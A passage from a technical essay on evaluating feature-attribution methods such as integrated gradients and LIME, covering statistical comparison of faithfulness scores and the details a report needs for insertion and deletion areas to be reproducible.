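On Adult, IG leads gradient times input by 0.0002. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.0007, so the lead is no evidence that IG is better. IG leads AGOP-IxG by 0.0065, with a standard error of about 0.001. That gap is probably real, though four runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. It is also small, averaging 1.3 percentage points of accuracy over the sweep (0.0065 divided by 0.5, because the sweep covers half the features).

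The order changes on Credit, where LIME is first and IG fourth. An evaluator could fairly report that IG did slightly better than AGOP-IxG on Adult, but the table gives no basis for ranking the five methods on tabular data in general. The paper also concludes that no method dominates. More runs would narrow the intervals, but the methods would still rank differently on the two datasets. The four runs required 200 retrained models and about seven hours on an A100 graphics processor, and halving the standard errors would take 16 runs and about 28 hours.

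Checking whether two methods' intervals overlap is a crude test when both explain the same inputs. Suppose method A has areas of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10 on three inputs, and method B has 0.88, 0.48 and 0.08. The areas vary far more across inputs than between methods, yet A leads by 0.02 on every input. Evaluators should compute the difference for each input and put the interval around the average difference. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* applies a paired test, the Wilcoxon test, to 1,000 images and finds p-values below 0.001 for Ra-NEM's average leads. With so many images, even a trivial lead can be statistically significant, so evaluators should report the size of the difference along with the p-value.

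An interval also accounts only for what the evaluator varied. Ozyegen and colleagues draw random replacement values until the margin of error falls below 0.05%. The score is then precise for the given model and inputs, but retraining the model or using other inputs could still change it by more than that margin.

### What a report has to state

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey published a checklist of ten items, R1 to R10, for studies that use attributions. Under item R9, studies should include at least one measure of faithfulness, such as an insertion or deletion area, and at least one of stability. The item doesn't cover the range, grid or weights used to compute the area.

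One of their own sample reports gives an insertion area of 0.74 for IG on a ResNet-50. It specifies that IG explains the class score before conversion to a probability and uses a blurred image as its reference input. But a reader can't tell whether the insertion curve uses the same output and the same blur, how many pixels each step restores, or how many images the score covers.

To reproduce an area, a reader needs the following:

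| What to state | In the checklist? |
|---|---|
| Whether the test uses the original model, a fine-tuned copy or retrained models | Only through the choice of measure (R9) |
| The output on the curve, and whether the curve shows its level or its drop | For the attribution (R1), not for the test |
| The unit of removal, such as pixels, words or groups of columns | For the attribution (R2) |
| The order of removal, the use of signed or absolute scores, and the rule for ties | Signs only (R2) |
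| The replacement value | For the attribution (R3, R4) |
| The lowest and highest cut-off and every point between, as counts or shares, with the rounding rule | No |
| The weight of each point, including whether the starting point counts and what the sum is divided by | No |
| The number and selection of inputs, and whether the areas or the curves are averaged | No |
| The area for a random order under the same settings | No |
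| The number of repeats, the seeds, and an interval for the difference between methods | For sampling within the attribution (R7) |
| For a sparsity area, the scaling of the scores, the range of the band and the treatment of padding | Scaling only (R2) |

Authors can spare readers much of this reconstruction by publishing each curve's height at every cut-off. For 1,000 inputs and 100 steps, the resulting 100,000 numbers per method fit in a small file. Readers can then compute the area over the range that suits their use.
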